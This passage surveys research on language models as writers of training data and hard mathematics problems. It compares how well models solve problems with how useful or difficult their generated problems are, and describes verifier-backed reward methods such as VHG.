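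Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, came to a different conclusion. They had six models write or improve training data for mathematics, programming and following instructions, with 10,000 examples in each of nine settings. They then trained the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each dataset and compared it with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions, using over 10 million examples. Their measure is

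performance gap recovered = 100 × (trained student − untrained student) / (Meta's version − untrained student)

A dataset that brings the student halfway to Meta's version scores 50. The table shows results for two of the settings in which the models wrote new examples, and the average for all nine settings.

| Model that wrote the data | Solving (average score) | New mathematics examples | New programming examples | All nine settings |
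|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 20.6 | 73.6 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 8.9 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 16.1 | 41.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.4 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 9.6 | 58.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 6.5 | 55.7 | 15.9 |

The smallest Llama was by far the weakest solver, but its programming examples were more than twice as useful as Claude's. Kim and colleagues found no strong relationship between how well a model solves problems and how useful its examples are, either in the averages or in the individual settings. The small model may have succeeded because the student was the untrained version of the same model and learned more easily from a familiar style. However, that does not explain why the small model's mathematics examples were the least useful.

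The averages are consistent with better solvers producing better data. The top three solvers also produced the three best sets of data, in the same order, and the rank correlation between the second and last columns is 0.77. With six models, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in ten, so the sample is too small to establish the relationship or rule it out.

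The two experiments also reward different things. A duel gives no credit for an easy puzzle, but an easy example with a clear solution can teach a small model a lot. Duels score puzzles one at a time, while a training set of 10,000 examples is less useful if many are alike. Kim and colleagues trained on everything the models wrote, with no filter, so their measure combines the quality of the problems and the answers. A model could do well by writing unremarkable problems and explaining the solutions in a way that suited the small model being trained.

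Other recent contests fall in between. In *MathDuels*, the rank correlation between a model's solving rating and the average difficulty of its problems is about 0.59. Grok 4.20 was seventh of 19 as a solver and last as a writer, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was the worst solver and the eighth-best writer. *League of LLMs* (2025), which had eight models set programming questions for each other, found that o3-mini solved other models' questions well but wrote some of the easiest ones. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.69 between eight models' scores for writing and answering mathematics questions, though the writing score also depended on how well a model found mistakes in other models' answers.

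| Experiment | What counts as good writing | Models | Rank correlation with solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henniger and Poesia | Valid puzzles that the opponent fails to solve | 18 | 0.81 |
| Henniger and Poesia | Puzzles with a correct solution | 18 | 0.57 |
| Kim and colleagues | Data that improves a small model | 6 | 0.77 |
| Marro and colleagues | Hard questions, and finding errors in the answers | 8 | 0.69 |
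| Xu and colleagues | Average difficulty of the problems | 19 | 0.59 |

All of these correlations are positive, as we would expect when the models range from weak to strong. GPT-5.4 is better than GPT-4o at almost everything, so almost any two skills would be correlated in a group that includes both. The correlations help rule out the idea that writing and solving are unrelated, but they are less useful for choosing between two models of similar strength. Someone who needs a model to write examples would do better to test a few candidates on the actual task.

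### Making problems harder on purpose

A model can write much harder problems if it plans them and then revises them. Xu and colleagues tested this with the four best problem-writing models in their contest. When the models wrote a problem in one step, solvers got 5.1% of answers wrong. When the models first wrote a prompt for themselves about what would make a problem hard, the error rate rose to 9.5%. When they also revised each problem to make it harder, the rate reached 25.0%.

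The hardest problems were often short. GPT-5.2 wrote a technical question in topology, which 17 models solved, and a two-sentence question about coloring the corners of a 12-sided polygon, which only 11 solved. Solvers could tell which method to use from the wording of the topology question, but had to find a suitable way of counting for themselves in the coloring question.

New problems can also target a particular model's weaknesses. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* started from MATH problems that Llama 3.3 70B had failed five times in a row. Another model looked for patterns in these failures, such as trouble with divisibility and remainders, and Llama then wrote new problems based on those patterns. Llama solved 45% of the new problems about divisibility and remainders, compared with 77% of MATH.

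Each theme had only 20 problems, so 45% means nine correct answers. Llama solved at least 90% of the problems on six of the ten themes, which makes those problems easier than MATH. The method also has a serious weakness, because Llama's drafts are most often flawed on the topics where new problems would help it most.

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* deals with this by training the writer. The method, called VHG, uses one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to write problems with answers and another to solve them. If the writer simply earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it could succeed by writing nonsense. VHG therefore gives a reward only if a separate check accepts the problem and its answer:

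reward = 1 − (share of the solver's attempts that are correct), if the check passes

reward = 0, if it fails

For integrals, the check is exact because a computer can differentiate the proposed answer. The writer gets a seed function to work from. In one case, it started from x − arctan(x), divided by 1 + x², and differentiated the result to get

(2x·arctan(x) − x²) / (1 + x²)²

The solver has to integrate this expression without knowing where it came from.

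The writer learned to produce valid problems first and hard ones later. Over the first 50 training steps, the share of valid problems increased from 30.6% to 65.2%, while the solver's success rate on them rose slightly, from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, 75.5% of the problems were valid and the solver's success rate had fallen to 17.6%. Validity and difficulty can therefore improve together when the writer gets reliable feedback on both, although there was a trade-off between them in the duels.

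By the third round of training, 8.7% of the writer's outputs were valid problems that the solver failed on every attempt. This is stronger evidence than a single failure, and the answers are certain to be right. The writer and the solver began as the same model, but training had changed both, so the result does not quite show a model failing at its own problems. The writer also had an advantage because it started from the answer.

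Training on VHG's hard problems raised the solver's accuracy on a set of competition integrals from 28.8% to 51.0%. Accuracy reached 38.8% with ordinary problems and at most 31.9% with R-Zero, an earlier method that uses the solver's most common answer as the label. R-Zero's labels become less reliable as problems get harder, and it has to leave out any problem for which no attempt supports an answer. VHG can keep a problem that the solver always fails, because the writer provides the label and a separate check confirms it.

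These rewards still define difficulty relative to a particular solver, so a problem that is hard now may be easy after another round of training. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) avoids this for optimization problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, by rewarding the writer according to how much work a fixed, exact program needs to solve each problem. Problems from different stages of training can then be compared on the same scale.
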